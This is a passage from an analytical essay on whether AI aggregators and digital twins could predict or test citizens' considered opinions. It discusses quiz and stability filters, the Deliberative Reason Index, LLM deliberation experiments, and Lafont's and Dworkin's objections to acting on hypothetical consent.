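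The follow-up survey shows how much error is unavoidable. In Achen's model, if the random error in each answer has variance *v*, the average squared difference between two answers from the same person is 2*v*, and a perfect forecast of the person's steady view has an average squared error of *v*. The lowest average squared error an AI system can achieve is therefore half the average squared difference between people's two answers. But if answers drift back towards their old values during the week, that difference also includes real change.

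Forecasts could also be probabilities. *Change My View?* (2026) asked language models how likely someone who had posted an opinion online was to change it after a reply. It used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person changed her mind, 0 if she did not), and compared the models with a forecast based only on the overall rate of change. Predictions about the defence tax should be tested against a similar baseline, because a model that does no better than adding the average shift from an earlier event to everyone's rating has learned nothing about individuals.

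The test would also need a control group and, ideally, several separate events on the same issue, for the same reasons as any Deliberative Poll. The model should make its forecasts before anyone publishes the results, and researchers should check its forecasts of the national total and each group's support as well as the individual errors.

This design also shows why predicting today's answers well is not enough to predict considered opinion. Even if a twin reproduces everyone's current answers perfectly, using them as the forecast assumes that no one's answer will change. Suppose Joan and her neighbour have the same background and both rate the tax 7. Joan has never thought about the £170, while her neighbour worked it out months ago and accepted it. A twin can predict both ratings without any information about which woman is likely to change her mind. Interviewing them about how they reached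 their views might help, but researchers could find out only by having both women study the question and checking whether their ratings changed.

The "After" column of the table can be filled in only for people who actually reflect, so it is empty for the millions who never study the tax. A model's accuracy in predicting participants' views is evidence about the others only if they would respond to deliberation in similar ways. Organisers could examine this by offering a larger payment to a random sample of those who declined, then checking whether the model was as accurate for those who then attended. They would also need to repeat the test on other subjects, since a model that predicted views on nuclear reactors might fail on income tax. These tests would not settle whether an accurate forecast gives a government any authority to act on it.

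### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious idea, called coherent extrapolated volition. In the June workshop paper *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) summarise the proposal's goal for AI as what humanity would collectively want if people were more rational, more knowledgeable and more united. This is an extreme form of predicted reflection because it concerns what everyone would want after improvements that nobody has undergone.

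Kazeev and Phan object that an AI system would have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation before it knew what to do. Nobody could check its answer by the test described above, because no group of people has become more rational and knowledgeable in the required way. A defender could reply that the proposal defines what a correct answer would be, much as Dahl's definition of interests does, and that ordinary deliberation provides some evidence about it. This reply reasonably defends the definition, but it does little to protect people from a system that acts on a mistaken estimate.

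Kazeev and Phan instead propose aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their aggregated preferences. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but often reward systems that agree with them. They also argue that widely held preferences can be harmful. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Their proposed AI would aim for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law, all of which they think researchers can check against outside standards. It could not deceive people for their own good, even if an idealised humanity would approve.

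Such a system would have to tell Joan accurately what the defence tax would cost and pay for. It could not tell her whether the tax was worth it, because Kazeev and Phan leave legitimate trade-offs between values to people's differing views. They also want researchers to develop systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. Those systems would be predicting considered opinion, so their predictions would need the same comparison with people who had actually received the information and thought about it.

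## Which tests of judgment an AI aggregator could apply

To check a prediction of considered opinion, one first has to recognise considered opinion in real people. An AI aggregator could try to do this while it collects their answers. It could quiz each person, repeat a question a month later, or tell them what a policy costs and ask whether they still want it. With any of these tests, some careless answers will pass and some careful ones will fail.

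An invented example shows how the mistakes affect a result. A government is considering free routine dental treatment for every adult, funded by a new tax of £100 a year per adult. An aggregator asks 1,000 people whether they want the benefit, without mentioning the tax, and 700 say yes. Of the 1,000, 400 have low incomes, and 320 of them say yes.

### Equal opportunity to learn

Dahl's criterion applies to the process, so the aggregator would test whether it was met using records of what people were offered: who received a briefing, in what language, how long they had to read it, and whether anyone answered their questions. An auditor would then compare groups. If 95% of the better-off respondents could open the briefing on their phones but only 60% of those on low incomes could, the opportunities were unequal. The auditor could not detect this from people's opinions, because those who never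 saw the briefing may agree with those who did.

An AI system can also provide the opportunity by translating the briefing, reading it aloud, simplifying it and answering questions at any hour, much like Dahl's imaginary television service. But it might serve some people better than others. Bächtiger (2022), in *Discourse Quality Index*, describes how researchers compare how many words members of different social groups speak in a discussion, and check whether people outside a group respond to its arguments. An auditor could similarly check a chatbot's logs to see whether questions in broken English get answers as full and accurate as questions in fluent English do.

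An audit that checks only whether a briefing was delivered would approve one that nobody could follow. Mary Scudder similarly argues in the same handbook that being present while someone speaks is an opportunity to listen, not evidence of listening. An audit that checks whether people used the briefing could reject a good one that they chose to ignore, so the auditor should also ask some non-users why they didn't use it. If the process fails the audit, the organisers should fix it and ask everyone again, because the respondents have done nothing to disqualify their answers.

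### Knowledge

A knowledge test should cover the issue itself, because Gilens found that general political knowledge is a poor guide to whether people know the facts that matter for a policy. For the dental benefit, the aggregator might ask what a filling costs now, who already gets free treatment, and how many adults put off treatment because of the price.

If each of these three questions has four possible answers and the pass mark is two, a person who guesses every time has a 10/64, or about 16%, chance of passing. With five questions and a pass mark of four, a guesser's chance falls below 2%, but more people with a decent grasp of the issue will also fail. Respondents can also look up the answers or ask a chatbot. This matters less if they read what they find, since they then know it.

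A woman who pulled out her own tooth because she could not afford a dentist may fail the quiz, although she knows something important about the policy. A man who has sensibly decided to trust his union's advice, as Dahl would have allowed, may also fail it.

### Stability

To test stability, the aggregator would ask the dental question again after a month, then once more in different words, and count the people who gave the same answer all three times. A person who tosses a coin each time has a one in four chance of passing, while someone who leans firmly one way, and gives that answer 87% of the time, has a 66% chance. Each further repeat of the question removes more coin-tossers and more people with real but slightly unsteady views.

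People who learn something during the month and change their minds will also fail, and party loyalists who have never thought about the issue will pass easily.

A language model can write dozens of rewordings of a question, but some may change what is being asked, as when "free dental care" becomes "dental care that your taxes pay for." To check for such changes, the aggregator could give each version to a random part of the sample in the first round. If the totals differ by more than chance would explain, people who later change their answers between versions may be responding to a real difference in the questions.

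### Acceptance of the consequences

Supporters of the benefit now read that they would each pay £100 a year. Opponents read how many adults go without treatment because of the price. The aggregator then asks everyone to answer again. In the example, 380 of the 700 supporters still want the benefit, and 210 of the 300 opponents still reject it.

A flat cost makes this test harder for poor people, since £100 is 1% of an income of £10,000 but only 0.1% of an income of £100,000. A supporter who thinks richer people should pay will also fail, although her view is coherent. The aggregator could reduce both errors by offering several taxes, including one that rises with income. It can do little about people who say they would pay and then resent paying.

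The surest way to test whether people accept a policy's cost is to ask them again once they have started paying it. A government could introduce the benefit and the tax in one region, then ask the same residents after their first payment. This is a far better test than telling people the cost beforehand, but the results come too late to inform the decision to start the scheme. They could inform a decision to continue or extend it. Even then, residents might change their minds for reasons other than the cost, such as badly run clinics.

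### What the tests do to the majority

An aggregator could count only the people who pass the tests. The table shows the tests for knowledge, stability and consequences applied in turn to the imaginary respondents.

| People still counted | Supporters | Opponents | Support | Share with low incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 700 | 300 | 70% | 40% |
| Passed the quiz | 440 | 210 | 68% | 31% |
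| Also gave stable answers | 330 | 180 | 65% | 27% |
| Also kept their view after reading its main drawback | 170 | 120 | 59% | 26% |

A majority still supports the benefit, but only 290 people remain after the filter. The filter keeps about 19% of people with low incomes and 36% of everyone else, so those who would gain most from free treatment lose much of their influence over whether it happens.

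If the aggregator had told supporters about the tax but told opponents nothing, all 180 informed and stable opponents would have remained, against 170 supporters, and support would have been 49%. Whoever chose the drawbacks could have decided whether the newspapers reported a majority. Leaving one paragraph out of the survey would have been enough, without any lie or unfair question. An aggregator can make this harder by letting each side write the drawbacks of the other's position and by running several versions on random parts of the sample. If the result depends on the version, it should publish the range of results.

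The last filter also discards people whose answers should count. A supporter who reads about the £100 and decides that the benefit is not worth it has answered the question the government faces. If the aggregator counts everyone's latest answer, 380 of the original supporters and 90 former opponents favour the benefit, or 47% of the whole sample. The filter gives 59% because it removes everyone who changed sides, and far more people had moved against the benefit than towards it. For a decision about a policy and its cost together, recording the new answer makes more sense than treating the change as a failure.

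### Consistency and the Deliberative Reason Index

A simple consistency test would look for contradictions in one person's answers, such as wanting a benefit while rejecting every way to pay for it. For groups, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) in *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) compares how far people agree about the considerations behind an issue with how far they agree about what to do. Any two people should agree about policy to the same degree that they agree about the considerations.

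Respondents sort about 20 to 40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree" and rank a smaller set of policies, usually five to ten. For each pair of people *i* and *j*, the researchers calculate two Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the pair's correlation on the considerations and *p*ᵢⱼ their correlation on the policies. For a group of *n* people, with *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs,

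DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |*c*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢⱼ| over all pairs).

A score of 1 means every pair is perfectly consistent. With 1,000 respondents, the aggregator would have to compare 499,500 pairs, which a computer can do easily.

Suppose three people rank four statements about dental care and four policies, with 1 for the one they favour most.

| | Joan | Amir | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Considerations* | | | |
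| Nobody should go without treatment because of the price | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Treating decay early saves money later | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Taxes are already too high | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Adults should pay for their own teeth | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| *Policies* | | | |
| Free treatment for everyone | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Free treatment for people on low incomes | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Free check-ups only | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No change | 4 | 4 | 1 |

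With four items, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Joan's and Amir's rankings of the considerations differ by one place on two statements, so their correlation is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The other correlations follow in the same way.

| Pair | Considerations | Policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan and Amir | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Joan and Beth | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
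| Amir and Beth | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The average gap is 0.4, so the DRI is 0.2. Joan and Beth don't lower the score, because they disagree as much about the concerns as about the policies. Amir lowers it because he shares most of Joan's concerns but prefers a much smaller programme. Suppose he then learns in a discussion that check-ups alone would leave people unable to pay for fillings. He now ranks free treatment for people on low incomes first and free treatment for everyone second. The gaps for his pairs with Joan and Beth close and the DRI rises to 1, although Beth still opposes every new benefit.

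If Beth had instead given in and copied Joan's policy ranking while keeping her own considerations, the DRI would have fallen to −1.4. Niemeyer and colleagues consider this a strength of the index, since pressure to conform should lower the score. But the scale is supposed to stop at −1, so the index also has a flaw. The formula above is the version for large groups, which *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses. *Deliberative Reason Index* (Niemeyer and Veri, 2022) adjusts the formula for group size, but the adjustment for three people would lower the score of Beth's group further, to −2.6. The flaw matters little for large groups, but the scores of very small groups need careful interpretation.

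### What happened in 19 forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI before and after 19 deliberative forums, most of which brought together randomly selected citizens. It rose in 16 and fell in three. Eleven of the rises were statistically significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test. Two of the studies included control groups, who answered the survey twice without deliberating.

| Group | People | DRI before | DRI after |
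|---|---|---|---|
| Road through a Queensland rainforest | 12 | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, with extensive group building | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, with a briefing on how to deliberate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, control group | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Genome editing in Australia | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing, control group | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 52 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

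In the Queensland case, a citizens' jury discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest. Most members already agreed that the forest and the nearby reef mattered, yet their preferences ranged from upgrading the road to closing it. Niemeyer and Veri blame misleading claims from both sides of the public debate. After the discussion, the members' considerations had changed little, but a strong majority now wanted to close the road. A poll that recorded only how preferences changed could not have shown that the discussion brought members' preferences into line with concerns they already had.

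Across the forums, deliberation raised individual scores by about 0.11 on average. The increases were larger when the organisers began with "group building", in which participants worked out their own rules for the discussion. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones. These results call for caution because the Uppsala control group's score changed by 0.12 without any deliberation, though this change was not statistically significant. The analysis also covers only the 387 of 722 participants who completed both surveys, and they may have been more committed than the rest.

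### What the index misses

Random answers can produce a DRI well above 0, although Niemeyer and Veri say 0 is what one would expect if nobody had real attitudes. When people answer at random, their correlations cluster around zero, and they cluster more tightly as the number of items increases, which raises the DRI. With 30 statements and five policies, random answers would produce a DRI of about 0.1. With ten policies it would be nearly 0.4, which is higher than many of the forums scored before they began. An aggregator should shuffle the answers among respondents, recalculate the index many times, and report how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. Niemeyer and Veri do warn against comparing scores from different surveys.

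A group can also earn a perfect score of 1 without thinking. A thousand copies of one respondent would do so. So would the followers of two parties, if each party gave its followers a list of beliefs and a matching list of policies and they copied both. They would agree completely with their own side and disagree with the other side as much on considerations as on policies, so every gap would be zero.

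The index can wrongly penalise people with unusual reasons. Researchers can score each person by averaging her gaps with everybody else, but this score depends on who else is in the group. Amir might prefer check-ups because he doubts that the government could hire enough dentists for anything larger, but none of the four statements mentions dentists. He might have looked entirely reasonable if Joan and Beth had shared his doubt, or if the survey had included it. Niemeyer and Veri accept that a survey can produce an artificially low score if it omits a pivotal consideration, and a high one if its statements are vague.

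This problem affects how to interpret one of their results. Before any deliberation, they found a DRI of 0.39 among 43 climate sceptics and 0.59 among 59 non-sceptics. They conclude that the sceptics reasoned less well, which is consistent with other research on motivated reasoning. But the survey may also have handled some of the sceptics' considerations badly. In one climate forum, the most committed sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the group's score then improved. An aggregator that tried to maximise the DRI could raise it in the same way by excluding dissenters, so the index is useful for describing a group but unsuitable for deciding which of its members to count.

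### The index and language models

Flechtner used the DRI to test whether language models can deliberate with one another. In each of 1,980 runs, five AI agents completed the survey for one of 12 real citizens' assemblies twice. In two-thirds of the runs, they discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may perform differently. The underlying study, *Can LLMs deliberate?*, released its simulation as an open benchmark called DelibSim, which anyone can use to test newer models.

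The agents sounded like good deliberators. Software that rates justification, respect and engagement gave them 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for people in a European Deliberative Poll. But even when their instructions spelled out the norms of deliberation, discussion raised their DRI by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 for the human assemblies. The 95% confidence interval for the agents' gain, which allows for differences between topics, ran from −0.004 to 0.076. Their DRI rose most on a question about a local bridge and fell on Swiss health-care reform and begging in Uppsala, where values conflict more.

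The agents also agreed too much before deliberating. Flechtner measured the average distance between participants' survey answers, which was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for the agents. When he gave the agents profiles based on real respondents, the distance rose to 27.7, more than among people, but their DRI did not improve. People had moved closer together mainly in their policy preferences, while the agents with profiles moved closer in their considerations and kept their preferences, as if they were finding new reasons for what they already preferred. This was a small pilot of 60 runs.

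Flechtner also reports a study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared the answers of 54 language models with those of 526 people who had taken part in deliberations. The people averaged 0.34 on the index and the models averaged 0.18, although 31 of the models did about as well as people overall.

An aggregator could still calculate the DRI from real people's answers, but these results suggest that it should not first fill gaps in the survey with simulated respondents. Digital twins vary too little, which could make a divided public appear to share one view of the issue.

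### Emotional and moral resolution

There seems to be no accepted measure of what Yankelovich called emotional and moral resolution. Established tools mostly score what people say. The Discourse Quality Index, designed for parliamentary debates, records whether speakers give reasons, appeal to the common good or to their own group's interests, and respect opposing arguments. Bächtiger reports that software can reproduce human coders' scores with at least 80% accuracy.

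Hino's *Measuring the Quality of Deliberation Within* proposes an index for surveys. His team gave Japanese respondents information about nuclear power, then asked them for the reasons behind their own opinions and the reasons they thought other people had for theirs. This test is closer to the "representative thinking" that Yankelovich admired, since a respondent must at least be able to describe another point of view.

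An aggregator could put similar questions to every supporter of the dental benefit, but the scores would be a poor guide to moral seriousness. A woman who writes "I can't afford to have this tooth out" would get a low mark for the common good because she appeals to her own interest, while a well-off man who writes gracefully about fairness would get a high one even if he had never thought about the matter. Some researchers also ask coders to judge whether a speaker is sincere. The coders agree with one another about 80% of the time, but the impression they share may still be wrong.

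Asking people whether they feel torn does not solve the problem, because a person can think carefully about the tax and remain torn when both sides have strong arguments. Until someone develops a better test, the aggregator should report that it has not measured emotional or moral resolution, and should not treat fluent writing as evidence of it.

### Learning to pass

If passing the tests increases a person's influence, campaigns will teach their supporters to pass. A campaign for the dental benefit could publish the quiz answers, remind supporters to answer "yes" every time, and tell them to say they accept the tax. In the example, coaching 100 supporters who would otherwise have failed would raise filtered support from 59% (170 of 290) to 69% (270 of 390). The ordinary poll already counts those 100 people, so it would stay at 70% and give campaigns no reason to coach them.

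Coaching can do some good when it teaches facts. Someone who memorises the price of a filling has learned it, and a campaign could teach thousands of people the main facts. Coaching people to say they accept a policy's drawbacks is worse. The aggregator can draw its quiz from a large bank of questions and vary the order of its other questions, but it has no easy way to tell sincere acceptance from a rehearsed answer.

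Tests of written reasons are probably the easiest to cheat. Bächtiger warns that a politician could score highly on every indicator of the Discourse Quality Index while engaging in "sophisticated cheap talk". A respondent without a politician's skill can now have a chatbot write her justification. Flechtner's agents scored very close to humans on discourse quality, although they held no views about health care or bridges.

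### Filtering and labelling

To use a test as a filter, someone has to choose a pass mark. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, note that research on deliberation has not established thresholds for high and low quality. Bächtiger ranked 180 speakers at the European Deliberative Poll by whether they gave reasons and responded to others. About 28% reached the top level, which required a sophisticated argument and an explicitly respectful response, and 73% reached at least the middle level. The choice of level can therefore greatly change how many people pass, and nobody has a neutral way to make it.

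Combining several tests into one score would hide further choices about how to weigh them. In 29 parliamentary debates, the correlation between how well speakers justified their positions and how much respect they showed for opposing demands and arguments was only 0.08, so someone would have to decide how much respect makes up for a poorly justified position. They would also have to decide how much weight to give knowledge and stability.

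Agreement on the pass mark would not make a filter democratic. If the dental consultation is binding, counting only the 290 people who passed violates Dahl's criterion of voting equality as plainly as turning the other 710 away from a polling station. Brennan would accept this inequality if the decisions were better. The objection is weaker if the consultation is only advisory. Even then, the filter is less equal than a random-sample survey, which also leaves out most of the public but gives each person the same chance of inclusion. The filter gives people with low incomes about half the chance that everyone else has.

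A label adds information about the answers without excluding anyone from the count. The aggregator could report that 70% of respondents want the dental benefit, but only 47% favour it after each side has read the main drawback of its position. It could add that 65% passed a short quiz on the issue, that supporters were much less likely than opponents to keep their view, and that it did not test whether people would accept a real tax bill. A minister who reads this learns that many people support the benefit but many of them change their minds after reading its main drawback, and that she might do better to look for another way to fund it.

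Labels can still do harm. If each answer carries a label such as "uninformed", officials may ignore the people labeled this way, who are disproportionately poor, without admitting it. Publishing the test results only as totals would reduce this risk. So would reporting each income group's opinions alongside its opportunities to learn, since someone may score low on a quiz because the briefing would not open on an old phone.

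## Whether the reflection must have happened

Suppose 40% of the public supports an extra penny on income tax for defence, and support reaches 60% among the participants in a well-run Deliberative Poll. If the government then raises the tax, it acts on a conclusion that most taxpayers have not reached. The same problem would arise if the government acted on an AI aggregator's forecasts of everyone's considered view, even if those forecasts were accurate.

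### Lafont's objection

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that the actual people should rule, rather than the counterfactual people. "Democracies are stuck with the people they have," she writes, so a reform counts as democratic only if those people come to support it.

Lafont argues against proposals to let minipublics make binding decisions. Supporters of these proposals claim that deliberation filters out ill-informed opinions and that random selection makes the members a mirror of the public. She thinks that neither claim justifies giving a minipublic this power, even when the two are combined.

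If a panel is justified by its better decisions, its members need not mirror the public. It might decide better if it included foreign experts, or if it excluded citizens with a stake in the issue, as courts exclude jurors with a stake in the case. This justification also makes it hard to explain why an uninformed public should vote in elections.

If the justification for relying on a minipublic is that its members are like everyone else, it fails once they have studied the issue, because their views are no longer typical. They were also never all like Joan. When a Deliberative Poll ends 60–40, she cannot be sure she would have joined the 60%, since the other 40% read the same briefing and heard the same experts. She could examine each side's reasons to find out where she stands, but then she would be relying on her own judgment rather than the minipublic's.

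Such a minipublic asks Joan for what Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls "blind deference". In her account, deference is blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made herself if she had thought about it with the relevant information. Joan may know nothing about defence procurement and still follow her union's advice without deferring blindly, as long as she has reason to think the union shares her values.

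### Fishkin's reply

Fishkin replied that the government has to decide somehow, and that ordinary polls mostly give it people's impressions of headlines and sound bites. He described a 2011 Deliberative Poll in Japan on replacing the state pension with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% before the event to 29% after it, apparently because participants did not want to bear the investment risk themselves. He asked which result a democratic government should follow, and compared this to choosing between a jury's vote before a trial and its vote afterwards.

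The Japanese figures also help to answer Lafont's point about individuals. Of every 100 participants, 69 supported the funds at first. At most 29 of them can have kept that view, so at least 40, or 58% of the supporters, must have dropped it. A citizen who liked the funds and knew of nothing that set her apart from other supporters should therefore have expected to change her mind. That is a reason to expect a match, though not a strong one. If she knew of a relevant difference, such as a long career in investment, she should have looked at how participants like her responded.

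The comparison with a jury is less convincing, because a court does not ask the defendant to regard the verdict as her own decision, whereas citizens in a democracy are supposed to govern themselves. A government could also publicise the participants' reasons and try to persuade everyone else before it acts, an option that Fishkin's question leaves out, though some decisions are too urgent for this.

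### Other replies

Fishkin's reply appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy* about Lafont's book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. Another contributor, the political theorist Robert Goodin, argued that people can use their own judgment to decide whom to follow. He imagined a citizen who accepts majority decisions because she has studied a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person her way as often as possible. Lafont agreed that this citizen is not deferring blindly.

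This concession weakens Lafont's case against minipublics. If a representative sample splits 60–40 after deliberating, a randomly chosen citizen who had also deliberated would probably have sided with the 60%, and the same is true of a majority of any size. But this holds only on average. Members of a small religious community may know from experience that they usually end up in the minority, and her objection still applies to them.

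Goodin also imagined a citizen who defers to the majority because she thinks it is most likely to be correct. Lafont considers this deference blind, since a correct decision may conflict with the citizen's values. In Lafont's view, people make a decision their own by working out how it fits with their other beliefs. Someone might accept the gene editing of human embryos only because the majority favours it. She would not know whether the technique is harmless or whether its benefits outweigh serious risks, so she could not tell what else she is committed to. This is a good account of what it takes to understand a decision, but it sets a high standard for ordinary politics. Many people who vote for a party could not explain how its tax policy fits with their other beliefs.

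André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg proposed that citizens treat a minipublic's recommendation as a cue, and look into the issue further if the recommendation contradicts their opinion or passes with only 52%. Lafont finds this sensible, but she worries about people with no opinion who vote as the minipublic recommends. Their votes could raise support for a policy from 65% to 80% and make it look far more popular than it is. An aggregator could inflate support in the same way if it filled in missing opinions with forecasts and did not report the forecasts separately.

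James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien surveyed people in Northern Ireland about a citizens' assembly. Respondents were more willing to accept its conclusions if they saw the members as people like themselves, even after the researchers accounted for whether respondents liked the outcome. Lafont replies that deferring to an assembly is not legitimate just because people feel that it is. Respondents also wanted the assembly to include members who shared their position on the issue, so having ordinary citizens as members was not enough.

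### What Lafont would use minipublics for

Lafont wants minipublics to influence public debate. If a minipublic disagrees with majority opinion, campaigners can cite its conclusion to make the majority reconsider, or submit it to a court as evidence of considered opinion. If it agrees with the public but the law differs, officials lose the excuse that voters do not understand the issue. Her example is background checks for gun buyers, which 85% of Americans supported but Congress did not pass. If the public has no opinion, as with many trade agreements, a minipublic can warn people that the decision matters to them.

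She accepts some kinds of power. In her replies to critics, she welcomes Ronald van Crombrugge's proposal for assemblies that citizens themselves initiate. Citizens would choose the proposals, and the assembly would decide which to recommend to parliament. She also thinks well of Deliberation Day, a plan by Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman for a national holiday on which the state would pay every voter to deliberate. Her remaining disagreement with Fishkin is mostly about what a government may do when only a few people have deliberated.

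A minipublic's majority gives Joan only weak evidence of what she would have decided, but a digital twin, an AI model of her, is designed to predict exactly that. If it were accurate enough, she would have a better reason to follow it than to follow her party, and doing so would not be blind deference by Lafont's definition. The definition therefore cannot rule out governing by predictions of what citizens would decide. Lafont has other objections, because she thinks that citizens need equal and continuing opportunities to influence decisions, and that nobody else can fit a decision into Joan's beliefs for her.

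### Hypothetical and normative consent

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to relying on agreements that never took place. He was criticising John Rawls's theory of justice, which derives principles from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. Nobody can force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

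Better information does not turn a forecast into an agreement. This answers the possible objection that Dworkin's imaginary seller was ignorant, whereas an aggregator would forecast what Joan would say if she were well informed. Suppose Joan would sell her car for £3,000 if she knew that the gearbox was about to fail. A mechanic who knows this can advise her to sell, but he can't leave £3,000 on her doorstep and drive the car away.

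Dworkin accepted that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to a good reason for a rule, such as its fairness to everyone, but that reason, rather than the agreement, then justifies the rule. Similarly, a forecast that Joan would accept the defence tax may be evidence that the tax is in her interests, but it does not show that she has agreed to it.

Estlund uses what he calls "normative consent" to justify authority without actual consent. In his example, a flight attendant trying to help injured passengers after a crash tells another passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that Joe's refusal has no force because it is morally wrong, so he is under her authority just as if he had agreed.

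Normative consent depends on what Joe should agree to, not what he would agree to. He might be so selfish that no amount of reflection would change his mind, and the flight attendant would still have authority over him. A perfect forecast of Joe's considered view would therefore be irrelevant. Estlund's argument would justify government by forecast only if Joan would be wrong to refuse it, which would be hard to show when the country could hold an ordinary vote instead.

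Consent may also be irrelevant in the example, since Joe may have to obey simply because he has a duty to help injured people. If so, the argument gives even less support to a forecast, which concerns only what people would agree to.

### Whether "what she would think" has one answer

Anyone who forecasts Joan's considered view assumes there is one such view to predict. Moral philosophers have debated a similar assumption in "full-information accounts" of well-being, according to which what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Dahl's definition of interests is an account of this kind.

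David Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what it is like to live each one. She might try them one after the other, but the first would affect how she experienced the second. Someone who has lived in a modern city cannot experience Amish life as a person who has never known anything else does. She could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end, but it is unclear why anyone should trust her judgment after that.

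Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person's response to information depends on their personality and on the order in which they learn things. Nobody could take in everything about their possible lives without very different powers of memory, imagination and reasoning. A Joan with those powers might be so different that the real Joan would have no reason to accept her advice.

These arguments are strongest for choices between whole lives. Joan can understand a loss of £170 a year without becoming someone else. But the order of information can matter even for small questions, as in the experiment where more Americans agreed to admit communist reporters after answering a question about American reporters in Russia.

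Suppose that researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same accurate facts about the defence tax. One group reads about the military threat first, and 55% of its members support the tax. The other reads about the cost first, and 45% support it. The share of people whose answers depend on the order could be as low as 10%, if starting with the threat wins some people over and never puts anyone off. It could also be 100%, if 55% would support the tax only after reading about the threat first and the other 45% only after reading about the cost first. Researchers cannot tell from this experiment which case is true, because each person can read the facts for the first time in only one order.

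An AI system could simulate Joan's response to both briefings, but researchers could check only one prediction against her real answer. If both predictions are accurate but differ, Joan has no single considered view, and the system's output should show that her answer depends on the briefing. An official who reports only one of the predictions is in effect choosing the answer.

This difficulty will often not matter. If every fair order of presentation leaves a clear majority in favour of the tax, the government can say that an informed public would support it, even if individual answers vary with the order.

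### What the reflection is for

Whether the reflection has to take place depends on its purpose.

| Purpose | Opportunity for reflection | Actual reflection | Counterfactual reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering a person's interests | Not enough if unused | Good evidence | Enough in principle, if the estimate is accurate |
| Authorising a decision | Enough, if she can also vote | Desirable but not required | Not enough |
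| Making support last once costs arrive | Not enough if unused | Often needed, but no guarantee | Can only predict whether support will last |
| Educating citizens | Not enough if unused | Required | Useless |

A doctor can discover that a diet would be good for a patient who has never thought about it. In the same way, an analyst could discover Joan's interests without her help, if there is a single answer and the method is reliable. But researchers would still have to test the method on people who have actually reflected.

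Authorising a decision is different because it is something Joan has to do. A signature usually binds a person who did not read the contract, as long as she had a fair chance to read it. Similarly, Joan can vote on the tax after ignoring every leaflet. Requiring actual reflection would violate voting equality, since the votes of people who had not reflected would not count. Counterfactual reflection is not enough because it involves no act by Joan, and neither does Brennan's simulated election.

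For support to last, the people who will pay usually need to have thought about the cost. Legislators in 1988 could have learned from a good forecast that older Americans would turn against the Medicare surcharge, but the forecast would not have made anyone willing to pay it. Support can also last without much reflection, because people get used to a tax or like what it pays for. Reflection may not be enough either, since participants in America in One Room eventually returned to their old views, according to PolicyEd.

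Lafont's discussion of criminal sentencing concerns the same purpose. The philosopher Philip Pettit worried that after a horrific crime, politicians can win votes by demanding harsher sentences, even if these would do no good. He proposed giving control of sentencing to a commission that includes members of the public. Lafont objects that the commission would leave everybody else as easy to manipulate as before. She thinks politicians in Europe would struggle to bring back the death penalty because most Europeans firmly reject it. This is plausible, but she cites no evidence that Europeans reached this view by thinking about it. They may hold it only because they grew up in countries without executions.

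Education requires actual reflection because Joan learns nothing from a forecast she never sees. A government can give her the opportunity to reflect but cannot make her use it.

This helps explain why Dahl and Yankelovich set different requirements. Dahl wanted to know when a group of equals has made a decision democratically, so it makes sense that his criterion requires an opportunity to reflect. His definition of interests can be counterfactual because it serves a different purpose.

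Yankelovich wanted leaders to know whether the public would still support a policy after feeling its consequences, and he wanted citizens to become willing to make sacrifices. He was right that there are no shortcuts to that willingness, because nobody else can come to terms with a tax for Joan. But his own organisation used a shortcut to inform leaders, who could estimate from the results of a Choicework Dialogue what the rest of the public might eventually think. An accurate AI forecast could in principle serve the same purpose, and Yankelovich would have no reason to reject it.

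### Ratification

Ratification is a possible compromise between counterfactual and actual reflection. An aggregator estimates a person's considered view and sends it to her to accept, amend or refuse before it counts. Joan might receive this message: "We think you would accept an extra penny of income tax for defence if the government also protected health spending." If she accepts, the view is her own rather than a forecast. This answers Dworkin's objection, because her agreement is no longer hypothetical.

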